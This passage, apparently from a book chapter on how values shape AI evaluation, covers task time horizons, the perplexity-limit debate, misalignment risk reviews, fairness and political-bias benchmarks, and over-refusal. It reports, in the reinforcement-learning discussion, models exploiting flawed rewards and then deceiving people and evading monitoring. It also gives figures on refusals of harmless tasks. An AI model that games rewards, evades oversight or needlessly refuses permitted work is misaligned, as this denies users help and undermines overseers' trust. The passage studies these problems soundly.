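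Governments have mostly told developers to set thresholds but let them choose the levels. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish the thresholds they use to identify catastrophic risks. The European Union's code of practice calls for measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the system hasn't reached. A developer could comply with either while setting much higher or lower thresholds than its competitors.

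### How long a task can a system complete?

A threshold for automated research needs some measure of how much work a system can do unsupervised. METR's *time horizon* is the best known. METR has skilled people do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to an AI system and fits a curve to the results. If *t* is the time a person needs for a task, the system's chance of success is

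1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*b*),

where *b* determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is exactly one half, so *h* is the system's 50 per cent time horizon. A horizon of five hours means that the system succeeds half the time at tasks that take a person five hours, however long the system itself takes.

METR also reports the horizon for a success rate of 80 per cent, which can be far shorter. Its estimates for two systems from late 2025, which newer ones have since overtaken, show how much the choice matters:

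| Success rate | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 hours 49 minutes | 2 hours 42 minutes |
| 80% | 27 minutes | 32 minutes |

Claude Opus 4.5 was well ahead at 50 per cent reliability and slightly behind at 80 per cent. METR's estimates were rough, and the 95 per cent interval for the model's 50 per cent horizon ran from under two hours to more than twenty, so the five-minute difference at 80 per cent may be noise. Even so, Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 80 per cent was less than a tenth of its horizon at 50 per cent.

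Which success rate to use depends on the purpose. The 50 per cent figure suits people who want to follow progress over time, because the middle of the curve is easiest to estimate. A manager who wants to hand over work without checking it should look at the 80 per cent figure, and might well want one for 99 per cent.

An attacker may need much less reliability than the manager does. On the curve that fits the two figures for Claude Opus 4.5, the model would succeed about 43 per cent of the time at tasks that take a person eight hours. An attacker who could make four independent attempts, and could tell which had worked, would have an 89 per cent chance of at least one success. The same curve puts the 20 per cent horizon at more than 50 hours, although few of METR's tasks were anywhere near that long. Even the 50 per cent horizon may understate the danger if failed attempts have little consequence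 for the attacker and one success is enough to do the damage, but it may overstate the danger if a failed attempt would alert the police.

### OpenAI's proposal to limit perplexity

In late 2026 researchers at the leading companies argued about a simpler measure. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had already written that no company could responsibly keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer (The Next Web, *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*). In September, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, had called for the industry to slow down together, but KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) points out that this left open how to measure the pace. On 22 November, Pachocki proposed a way to measure it in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026).

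Developers train a language model in two main stages. In *pretraining*, it learns to predict the next *token*, a word or piece of a word, in an enormous quantity of text. In *reinforcement learning*, developers reward it for such things as solving problems and writing working code. *Perplexity* measures how well a system predicts unfamiliar text after the first stage. If the system gives each token that comes next a probability *pᵢ*, its average loss over *N* tokens is

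loss = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *pᵢ*,

and its perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A system that always gave the right token a 50 per cent chance would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2. Lower figures are better.

Pachocki thinks most other methods in AI harness an intelligence that comes from pretraining, so he would track it. He also published OpenAI's figures, measured on some of the company's internal code. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a system that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at losses between 0.70 and 0.68.

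He proposed "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", which developers would promise not to cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour met a definite milestone. Such a limit could soon have taken effect. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the earlier pace and less than five months at the later one.

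The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the graph's shape was partly an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but thinks it possible because OpenAI had little text to test on. Mowshowitz also notes that scores from different companies are hard to compare, because companies divide text into tokens differently and train on different data.

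### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss "an excellent research tool", but found three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

The first is that loss can't register anything a system learns in the second stage of training. Kaplan compared OpenAI's losses with scores on an internal Anthropic index of general capability. The scores below come from 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, and the losses from a blogger, 极客慢生活 (2026), in *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*:

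| System | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902–0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902–0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902–0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three systems have almost the same loss, but their scores differ by up to 22 points. A loss limit of 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. The index is Anthropic's own, so it is hard to know how large these differences are in practice. On Epoch AI's similar public index, the best systems gain about 16.6 points a year. If the two scales are comparable, the 15.5 points between GPT-4o and o1 equal about eleven months of progress that doesn't show up in the loss.

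Kaplan's examples come from a period that suits his argument, but they are still a good guide to what might happen under a limit on loss. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years later, so almost all the progress in those years had to come from elsewhere. Pretraining has improved quickly since then, and loss has presumably become more informative. But a limit on loss would recreate the earlier situation by design, since developers who weren't allowed to improve pretraining would put their effort into the second stage.

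Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates how much progress would continue under a limit on perplexity. He fitted an equation to 19 downloadable systems released between January 2025 and July 2026, predicting their scores on Epoch AI's index from their loss and release date. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points for the best downloadable systems. A limit on perplexity could therefore at most roughly halve the pace of progress, though the estimate of the remaining pace ranges from 35 to 75 per cent of the current one. Ivanov cautions that the result may not hold for the leading companies' systems, particularly once a limit has changed what their researchers work on. He also found little difference between measuring perplexity on code and on ordinary web text, which weakens the complaint that OpenAI's figures reflect only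 better training on code.

Kaplan's second objection is that developers could easily make their system's loss look worse without weakening the system. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example. A system that never produced the letter Z would give Z a probability of zero even when it was the next letter in the text. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the system's loss would be infinite, although it could still be extremely capable. Anyone would notice this trick, but a company could find subtler ones, and a change to the training method made for ordinary reasons might have the same effect. Auditors would then have to read the company's code and data and decide what counts as cheating.

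The third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to make systems behave in unintended ways. If a training task is scored badly, the system can earn its reward by exploiting the flaw. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic has evidence that flawed training tasks contributed to some recent incidents. 极客慢生活 cites Anthropic research from November 2025 in which systems that had learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to deceive people and evade monitoring.

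Kaplan wants developers to track three things besides loss: a system's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. This is closer to Pachocki's position than the dispute suggests, because Pachocki had written of "other measurements" from the start and had also acknowledged that perplexity misses advances outside pretraining. Kaplan's first objection defeats a limit based on perplexity alone, which Pachocki did not propose.

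### Facts and tolerances in the perplexity dispute

Much of the disagreement is factual. Researchers can find out how much systems improve at a fixed loss, how well auditors detect tricks, and whether more reinforcement learning leads to more bad behaviour. Other parts depend on which mistakes people are willing to accept.

Suppose that without a limit, developers would release 5 dangerous systems over the next few years. A limit on perplexity would stop 2 of them and delay 8 harmless ones. The limit is worth having if a dangerous release is more than 4 times as bad as delaying a harmless system. Now suppose Kaplan is right about reinforcement learning, and the limit leads developers to build one additional dangerous system. The limit would then prevent only one dangerous release on balance, so a dangerous release would have to be more than 8 times as bad. If it led to two additional dangerous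 systems, it would prevent none on balance and wouldn't be worth having, however bad a dangerous release would be.

Larsen and colleagues accept most of the objections but still favour the limit. They expect it not to slow progress outside pretraining, and they worry about an *overhang*, a stock of unused discoveries that could produce a sudden jump in capability once somebody relaxed or broke the limit. But they think a delay would usually be worth having and that people could improve a flawed standard over time, though they would prefer one that also restricted the build-up of unused discoveries. Their view depends partly on their belief that AI companies should slow down now, because neither the companies' safeguards nor society is ready for what is coming. Someone who thinks delay would cause many deaths, for instance by holding up new medicines, could agree with them about overhangs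 and auditors and still reject the limit.

The same belief explains why they aren't troubled by another problem that Pachocki himself raised, that perplexity isn't tied to evaluations people can act on. Nobody knows which dangerous abilities will appear at a loss of 0.70 and which at 0.65. This is a serious defect in a limit meant to stop a particular danger at the right moment, but it matters much less to someone who wants to slow everything down and would accept almost any level below the current one.

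### Who has to prove what?

Even if people agree on the evidence, the decision can depend on who has to prove their case. If a regulator may restrict a system only after showing that it is more likely dangerous than not, a system with a 4 per cent chance of being dangerous will go on sale. If a developer may release a system only after showing that the chance is below 1 per cent, the same system will not be released. For any probability between 1 and 50 per cent, neither side can prove its case, so the outcome depends on whether the default is to release or to restrict. The choice of default therefore works like a threshold and depends on inductive risk in the same way.

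For example, METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examines another part of the company's report, which claims that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from *misalignment*, meaning AI systems pursuing goals that their developers didn't intend. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but they called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

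Whether this review favors Anthropic depends on who has the burden of proof. METR's best guess is that the risk was low, which favors Anthropic if critics have to show that the systems are dangerous. But METR didn't think the report had shown that the systems are safe, which counts against Anthropic if the company has to prove safety.

The doubt about detection is the more serious criticism because Steel requires that a test of a claim be likely to give a negative result if the claim is false. Suppose the chance of high risk was 10 per cent before the report, and that reports on low-risk systems give a verdict of "low" 90 per cent of the time. If reports on high-risk systems wrongly give that verdict only 10 per cent of the time, a verdict of "low" reduces the chance of high risk to about 1 per cent. If they wrongly give it 60 per cent of the time, the chance falls only to about 7 per cent.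 Anthropic's report lists weaknesses of this kind among its limitations, including that its systems might have stronger hidden abilities, and might recognise tests more often, than the company believes.

Jurkovic and colleagues, writing for METR, agreed mainly because the systems' abilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or how it had trained the systems to behave. Limited ability becomes a weaker reason as systems become more capable, so a company that had met the burden of proof in July would have to meet it again for the next release, probably with different evidence.

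METR's reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions. But some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Outsiders who had to prove that the systems were dangerous would have lacked some of the most relevant facts. This is a practical reason to put the burden of proof on the developer, which has the evidence and can collect more.

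There is also a practical reason not to make the burden too heavy, which is that some of the best evidence that a system is safe comes from releasing it. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it agreed that the risk of catastrophe was "very low but not negligible", but said it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already been using the system for weeks without major incidents. A rule that demanded the same confidence before release could have kept the system from the public for lack of evidence that only a release could provide. A limited release to vetted customers would supply some of that evidence at less risk.

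Failing to show that an AI system is safe doesn't show that it is dangerous. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the February edition of the report didn't adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. That is a judgment about Anthropic's argument, and the claim could still have been true.

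## Can a benchmark measure ethics or fairness?

In a benchmark of ethics, fairness or political neutrality, people's values affect which answers count as correct as well as which questions are asked. In an arithmetic test, by contrast, anyone can check the answer key, whatever their values are. If a relative asks a hospital's AI system for a patient's diagnosis, a tester has to decide what the system should do before she can mark its response.

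### Is there a moral answer key?

LaCroix and Luccioni argue in *Metaethical perspectives on 'benchmarking' AI ethics* (2025) that nobody can build a benchmark that measures how ethical an AI system is. Such a benchmark would need morally correct answers to score against. Moral realists think these answers exist independently of what anyone believes. Other philosophers think moral claims only express attitudes, or are all false. Researchers who publish an ethics benchmark usually take realism for granted.

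The paper's main example is the Moral Machine Experiment, an online game in which people choose whom a driverless car should spare in an unavoidable accident, for example its passengers or pedestrians. A researcher could score a car's software by how often it matches the players' choices. LaCroix and Luccioni object that the game records what people say they want a car to do, which doesn't establish what it ought to do.

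Moral dilemmas also make poor test questions, because philosophers design them to bring out conflicts between theories. Some utilitarians would push a person off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five others. A Kantian would refuse, because pushing the person treats a human being merely as a means. Anyone writing an answer key for this case would have to side with one theory over the other.

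These points don't establish that an ethics benchmark is impossible. Realism is contested but may be true, in which case there would be correct answers to score against. LaCroix and Luccioni argue that, even then, a deployed system can meet endlessly many situations, and no set of test questions covers the rare ones, which may do the most harm. But the same is true of driving and medicine. If a system handles 1,000 randomly chosen situations without a mistake, we can be 95 per cent confident that its error rate in such situations is below about 0.3 per cent. That still allows up to about 3,000 mistakes in a million decisions, so a perfect score isn't enough to certify the system, but it does rule out many worse ones.

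The dispute about realism also matters less in easy cases, because rival moral theories often recommend the same action, as LaCroix and Luccioni accept. Utilitarians and Kantians, for example, both condemn helping someone poison a neighbour. A test made of such cases could detect an appalling system, even if it couldn't rank two decent ones.

### Whose values?

The argument doesn't rule out measuring agreement with a stated norm. Suppose the hospital forbids disclosing a diagnosis to relatives without the patient's consent, and testers find that the system did so in 12 of 500 conversations. Testers may have to interpret the rule in doubtful cases, but they don't need a theory of moral truth to apply it. They could also measure agreement with a named group, for example by reporting that the system sided with the majority of 1,000 Spanish nurses in 80 per cent of cases, though using only the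 majority view leaves out the nurses who disagreed.

LaCroix and Luccioni concede that researchers could perhaps benchmark social conventions, but stress that conventions vary and that a homogeneous team will tend to consider only its own. They object to presenting the result as a measure of ethics. A company whose car matched a survey better than a rival's could advertise it as more ethical, and buyers might trust it more than they should.

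They therefore prefer to talk about values rather than ethics, because values always belong to somebody and the word makes people ask whose they are. Suppose a driverless car should swerve into a barrier, killing its passenger instead of five pedestrians. Buyers may prefer a car that always protects the passenger, which gives the manufacturer a reason to build one. That car would score well for agreement with buyers' values and badly for agreement with pedestrians' values, and a reader who saw both scores would understand the conflict.

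The change of vocabulary makes the claims more accurate, but it doesn't settle whose values should count. Consulting the public doesn't settle this either, because someone still has to decide whom to consult. If most customers were happy for a system to mislead immigrants, a high score for agreement with customers would be alarming, and explaining why would require an ethical argument.

### When fairness criteria conflict

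Fairness seems easier to measure, because we can state it as an equality between groups. Suppose a court uses a classifier to flag defendants who are likely to reoffend. In the first group of 100 defendants, 50 will reoffend, and in the second group of 100, 20 will. The classifier flags 80 per cent of the reoffenders in each group, which is 40 people in the first and 16 in the second. In both groups, 80 per cent of the people it flags will reoffend, so it flags 50 people in total in the first group and 20 in the second.

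The classifier therefore wrongly flags 10 of the 50 people in the first group who won't reoffend (20 per cent), but only 4 of the 80 in the second (5 per cent). A defendant who won't reoffend is four times as likely to be wrongly flagged if he belongs to the first group, even though the flags are equally reliable and the classifier is equally good at finding reoffenders in both groups.

The court could equalise the false alarms, but only by making something else unequal:

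| What the court makes equal | What then differs | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection (80%) and reliability (80%) | False alarms | 20% | 5% |
| Detection (80%) and false alarms (20%) | Reliability | 80% | 50% |
| Reliability (80%) and false alarms (5%) | Detection | 20% | 80% |

With this classifier, both alternatives achieve equality by making the predictions worse for one group. In the second row, the court wrongly flags 16 harmless people in the second group instead of 4, and nobody in the first group is better off. In the third row, the court finds only 10 of the 50 reoffenders in the first group.

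Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derives the general result. If *p* is the share of a group who will reoffend, then

false-alarm rate = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − reliability) / reliability × detection rate.

The first term is 1 for the first group and 1/4 for the second. The other terms are the same for both, so the false-alarm rates differ by a factor of four. Whenever *p* differs between groups, a classifier with equal reliability and equal detection must have unequal false-alarm rates, unless it never raises a false alarm or never finds anyone.

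This result explains a dispute about COMPAS, a program that scores defendants in American courts. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that black defendants who didn't reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been labelled high risk. The developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk label was equally reliable for both groups. Both claims were correct. In the data that Chouldechova analysed, 51 per cent of black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants reoffended. If the label were equally reliable for both groups and detected the same share of reoffenders in each, the formula would give a false-alarm rate about 1.6 times as high for black defendants. COMPAS also detected a larger share of black reoffenders than of white ones, which widened the gap.

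Statistics can't settle which rate the court should equalise. Chouldechova calls fairness a social and ethical concept, and points out that courts use some risk scores to impose stricter penalties and others to offer help. If a flag means a longer sentence, a false alarm wrongs the person flagged. If it means help finding work, the people the classifier misses lose out, and equal detection rates seem more important.

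Some of Northpointe's defenders hold that fairness requires only that a given score indicate the same risk in every group. In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, Lippert-Rasmussen replies that we don't apply this standard to hiring. An employer's judgments can be less reliable for one group of applicants without being unfairly biased, and it is hard to see why algorithms should be different.

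The conflict also depends on the groups having different rates of reoffending. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) questions the usual assumption that the classifier doesn't affect these rates. If courts used the flags to offer help, and reoffending in the first group fell to 20 per cent, the conflict in the example would disappear. That is a reason to look beyond the classifier, but it doesn't help a judge who has to decide before the rates change.

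A longer list of criteria wouldn't guarantee fairness either. Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, prove that if two groups' data differ at all, a system can satisfy every criterion on a finite list and still violate another one. But any difference between the groups counts as a possible violation in the theorem, and some differences may not matter to anyone. People still have to decide which of the remaining differences are unfair.

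### Biddle on predicting reoffending

Biddle (2020), in *On Predicting Recidivism*, argues that machine learning systems depend on values in much the same way as human decisions do, because their developers have to make trade-offs. This challenges some people's hope that an algorithm will replace a judge's prejudices with neutral calculation. Biddle draws on inductive risk and stresses that the consequences can fall more heavily on some groups than on others.

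Setting the cut-off for calling a defendant high risk involves one such trade-off. Chouldechova cites estimates that missing a reoffender is from 2.6 to more than 15 times as bad as a false alarm. Under the rule used for the fall detector, a court that accepts a ratio of 2.6 should flag defendants whose chance of reoffending is above 28 per cent, and a court that accepts a ratio of 15 should flag those above about 6 per cent. Critics of ProPublica said its cut-off of 4 on COMPAS's ten-point scale was too low and suggested 7. The false-alarm rates were still clearly unequal at 7, so choosing a cut-off and choosing between kinds of fairness are separate value judgments.

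Biddle also discusses *Wisconsin v. Loomis*, a court case about using proprietary algorithms in sentencing. When a company keeps its algorithm secret, a defendant can't find out which trade-offs its designers made, let alone challenge them.

### Two tests of political neutrality

AI companies have a commercial reason to show that their systems are politically neutral. A US executive order of July 2025 aims to keep "woke" AI out of government. Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) reports that it wasn't clear how companies could comply. OpenAI and Anthropic each published a test for political bias that autumn.

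OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, ranging from emotionally charged liberal to neutral to charged conservative. OpenAI used GPT-5 to grade the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, expressing political opinions as the system's own, covering only one side unprompted, and refusing without good reason. On a scale from 0 (perfectly objective) to 1 (very biased), the older systems o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107, and OpenAI reports that GPT-5 reduced bias by about 30 per cent. Charged liberal questions led to the most bias.

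OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01 per cent of ChatGPT's answers to real users showed any sign of bias. Most conversations have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political answers could be much higher. If one answer in 1,000 were political, almost 10 per cent of those could be biased and the estimate would still be correct.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tested AI systems with 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. The requests in each pair took opposite political sides, for instance by asking for help with essays supporting Democratic and Republican healthcare policies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether the two responses were similarly helpful, detailed and well supported. Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed in 97 per cent of pairs, Grok 4 in 96, Claude Opus 4.1 in 95, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 94, GPT-5 in 89 and Llama 4 in 66. Anthropic gave its own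 systems instructions that encouraged even-handedness but tested GPT-5 and Gemini without them, so the small differences between the top-scoring systems mean little.

The two companies define neutrality differently. OpenAI grades each answer by itself, whereas Anthropic compares two answers. A system that amplified whatever its users believed could treat both sides alike and do well on Anthropic's main measure, but OpenAI's grader would penalise it. If a system attached slightly longer warnings to conservative essays than to liberal ones, each essay might look acceptable on its own, and only a comparison would reveal the pattern.

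Both tests also rely on a judgment about which disagreements deserve balance. OpenAI asks for more than one perspective where "multiple, legitimate viewpoints exist", and Anthropic asks for this where there is no empirical or moral consensus. A one-sided answer will seem accurate to someone who considers the question settled and biased to someone who doesn't. In LaCroix and Luccioni's terms, each company measures agreement with its own stated norm. That is legitimate as long as nobody mistakes it for a measure of neutrality itself. Anthropic acknowledges that there is "no agreed-upon definition of political bias".

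Using an AI system as the grader makes marking more consistent but doesn't show that the standard it applies is right. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed about even-handedness in 92 per cent of cases, while human graders in a similar test agreed in 85 per cent. But Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports a gap in the results for Llama 4, where GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one response sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

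### Neutral between what?

Later researchers have tried other definitions. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) give systems the same request about paired subjects, such as Christianity and Islam or Reagan and Obama. They score how consistently the two responses are framed separately from how helpful they are, because a system can look balanced by hedging everything and still be unhelpful. GPT-5.5 scored 38.0 per cent for consistent framing and 76.3 for helpfulness, while Mistral Medium 3.5 scored 31.1 and 82.9. The averages, 57.2 and 57.0, don't show this difference.

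The second measure, Helpfulness Consistency, has a misleading name, because Phan and colleagues calculate it by averaging the helpfulness of individual responses. A system that fully helped one side and refused the other would get 50 per cent, the same as a system that half-helped both. The pairs also contain a value judgment, since someone who thinks Reagan's record was much worse than Obama's won't expect equally harsh criticism of both.

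In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) asked 11 systems to write for, against and neutrally about 14 topics in 16 languages. They located each system's neutral passages between its own two extremes, so they did not have to choose a midpoint themselves. The language of the request accounted for about five times as much of the systematic variation as the choice of system. But 88 per cent of all the variation came from differences between individual passages, mainly because of how the requests were worded, so a single answer is poor evidence of a system's position. The method can detect that a system's neutral passages sit at different points in English and Greek, but not which point is neutral.

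Amayuelas and colleagues also applied a version of Anthropic's grading procedure with three different AI judges. The strictest judge rated 85.9 per cent of the pairs even-handed and the most lenient rated 97.2 per cent, so the strictest found five times as many failures. But gender, immigration and climate change scored worst with all three judges.

Refusals complicate these comparisons. *Poli-Bias* (2026) tests whether systems analyse legally equivalent conflicts in the same way when the countries change. In 22.3 per cent of pairs, one version of Qwen3.5 rejected the scenario's premise for one country but not the other. Leaving out pairs with refusals or rejected premises made the model look substantially less biased. Users would probably want those pairs counted if the system wouldn't discuss their own country's case.

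Evaluators can also let users define neutrality. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a study in which the political economist Andrew Hall and two co-authors found that users overwhelmingly perceived a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular systems, and that a small change to the instructions produced answers that more users trusted. This approach measures agreement with a named group, which suits a company that wants broad trust. But if most users held a false belief, an accurate answer might seem slanted to them.

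### The cost of refusing

A refusal test made up only of dangerous requests has a simpler flaw, which is that a system could get full marks by refusing everything. Testers therefore also need to count refusals of harmless requests, called *over-refusals*. As with the fall detector, reducing one kind of error tends to increase the other.

Suppose system A complies with 10 of 100 dangerous requests and refuses 2 of 100 harmless ones, while system B complies with 2 dangerous requests and refuses 12 harmless ones. B scores higher on the dangerous requests alone, with 98 per cent to A's 90, but A scores higher on the average of the two sets, with 94 per cent to B's 93. Neither score reflects how common dangerous requests are. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, then over 100,000 requests B will stop 8 more dangerous ones than A and needlessly refuse 9,990 more harmless ones. B is the better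 choice only if complying with a dangerous request is more than about 1,250 times as bad as a needless refusal, which may well be true of a request to help build a weapon.

Recent Claude systems show this trade-off. Anthropic tested cybersecurity requests to its programming tool and found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with safeguards that send some queries to an older system. It tuned them conservatively, and they caught some harmless queries, though they triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average.

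The refusal rate depends heavily on what people ask. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 very rarely refuses harmless questions about the company's usage policy, users' wellbeing and bias. But according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, it refused about 35 per cent of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a test of long practical tasks, after flagging science questions as biology or cybersecurity. The testing company Vals AI found that it refused nearly all questions on those two subjects.

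Better safeguards can reduce both kinds of error. Fable 5.1 blocked fewer harmless requests than Fable 5 did at launch. Because Fable 5.1 was also more capable at cybersecurity, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin and accepted that the safeguards would still block some harmless requests.

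## Do different value choices change the results?

If one AI system beat another on every test, it would rank higher whatever weights the tests were given, and people choosing between the two wouldn't have to decide whether coding matters more than medicine. A sceptic can argue that real systems come close to this because the strongest ones do well on nearly everything, so the choice of tasks and weights may be philosophically interesting but make little practical difference.

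Changing the weights can reverse a ranking only when tests disagree, and if the disagreement is small, the weights must be lopsided. Suppose system A leads system B by 10 points on one test and trails by 2 on another. B has the higher weighted average only if the second test gets more than five-sixths of the weight. If A led by only 3 points on the first test, more than three-fifths would be enough. The sceptic's claim therefore depends on how much real tests disagree, which researchers can check.

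### One factor behind many scores

They often use a *latent factor model*, a statistical model that explains many observed scores by a few hidden qualities. The simplest version has one general factor, like the *g* that Spearman estimated from people's test results:

score = test average + *λ* × *g* + remainder.

Here *g* is how much of the hidden quality a system has, and *λ*, the *loading*, is how strongly the test depends on it. The remainder covers special skills and luck. If we scale *g* and the scores to have a variance of 1, *g* explains *λ*² of the variation in a test's scores. If the remainders are unrelated, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. For example, with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8, *g* explains 81 per cent of the variation in one test and 64 per cent in the other, and the tests correlate at 0.72.

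In an Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Ryan Kearns analysed the scores of 4,395 downloadable systems on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of puzzles and language questions. In a standard factor model, one factor accounted for 72 per cent of the variation that the tasks shared. Kearns argues that this factor is mostly a stand-in for a system's size (its number of adjustable parameters). That seems too strong, because size predicts slightly less than half of the variation in the factor. Even after Kearns removed the part of each score that size predicts, the average correlation between tasks was 0.48.

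Kearns prefers a model that includes size and relates ability to scores by an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line. It has three main factors, with 41, 36 and 14 per cent of the shared variation. He attributes the change to including size, but the curve without size gave almost the same shares (41, 37 and 14 per cent), so the curve probably made the difference. How dominant the general factor looks therefore depends partly on a technical choice. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, earlier researchers also disagreed, with one group finding three factors in 2023 and another finding only one. But the sceptic's argument doesn't need a single factor, because all three of Kearns's main factors rise with size, so larger systems still tend to do better in all areas.

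### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI applies a similar idea to the leading systems. Its Capabilities Index combines dozens of benchmarks into one number, using a method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that puts systems and benchmarks on the same scale. If a system has capability *C*, and a benchmark has difficulty *D* and steepness *s*, the system's expected score is

1 / (1 + *e*^(−*s*(*C* − *D*))).

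Many systems have scores on overlapping sets of benchmarks, so Epoch AI can estimate all these numbers together and compare two systems that have no benchmark in common. It fixed the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a steepness of 0.1, we would expect Claude 3.5 Sonnet to score about 27 per cent and GPT-5 about 73 per cent.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looked for the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation. This sum, the *first principal component*, captured about half of the variation and gave the benchmarks positive weights, so systems that did well on one tended to do well on the others. A much smaller second component separated systems good at carrying out tasks on a computer from systems good at vision and advanced mathematics. The five systems ranked highest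 on this second component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude.

The essay offers two explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated. In a "contingent" world, developers have to work on each ability separately, and scores rise together because customers want all of these abilities. The second component is slight evidence for the contingent world, though it was only borderline significant. If the contingent explanation is right, the general factor partly reflects what developers and customers already value, and an ability that nobody pays for could lag behind.

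### Close competitors

Epoch AI also reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories, although an accompanying note reverses these two figures. Epoch AI warns that comparing systems with a wide range of release dates raises such correlations, because almost any test will rank a system from 2025 above one from 2019.

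Buyers usually choose among recent systems, for which the correlation can be much lower. If general ability has a standard deviation of 10 points among all the systems ever released, and the remainder on each test has a standard deviation of 3, two such tests correlate at 100 / (100 + 9), or 0.92. If general ability has a standard deviation of only 2 points among the current leaders, and the remainders vary as much as before, the correlation falls to 4 / (4 + 9), or 0.31.

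On Epoch AI's index in late 2025, Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0, GPT-5.2 scored 152.0 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 149.9, but their margins of error overlapped. The index couldn't reliably rank the three, so a buyer had good reason to look at the tests she cared about.

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, studied more than 4,000 downloadable systems on a public leaderboard. They estimated each system's general factor from its answers on six benchmarks, controlling for things like who had submitted it. The resulting ranking correlated at 0.86 with the leaderboard's own. About 90 per cent of the systems in the top tenth stayed there, but only one of those in the top 1 per cent did. This shows that a ranking can be stable overall even when the systems at the very top, where most buyers look, change. It doesn't show that values decide which system comes first, because Hardy and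 colleagues changed the statistical analysis and not anyone's values.

### Do rankings carry over?

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt makes a more limited claim than the sceptic. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, he argues that rankings often carry over from one dataset to another even when absolute scores don't. The ImageNet programs described earlier are one example. Researchers also built ImageNot, a set of noisy web pictures that matched ImageNet in size but was otherwise as different as they could make it. When they trained the main types of program from the ImageNet era on it from scratch, the programs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

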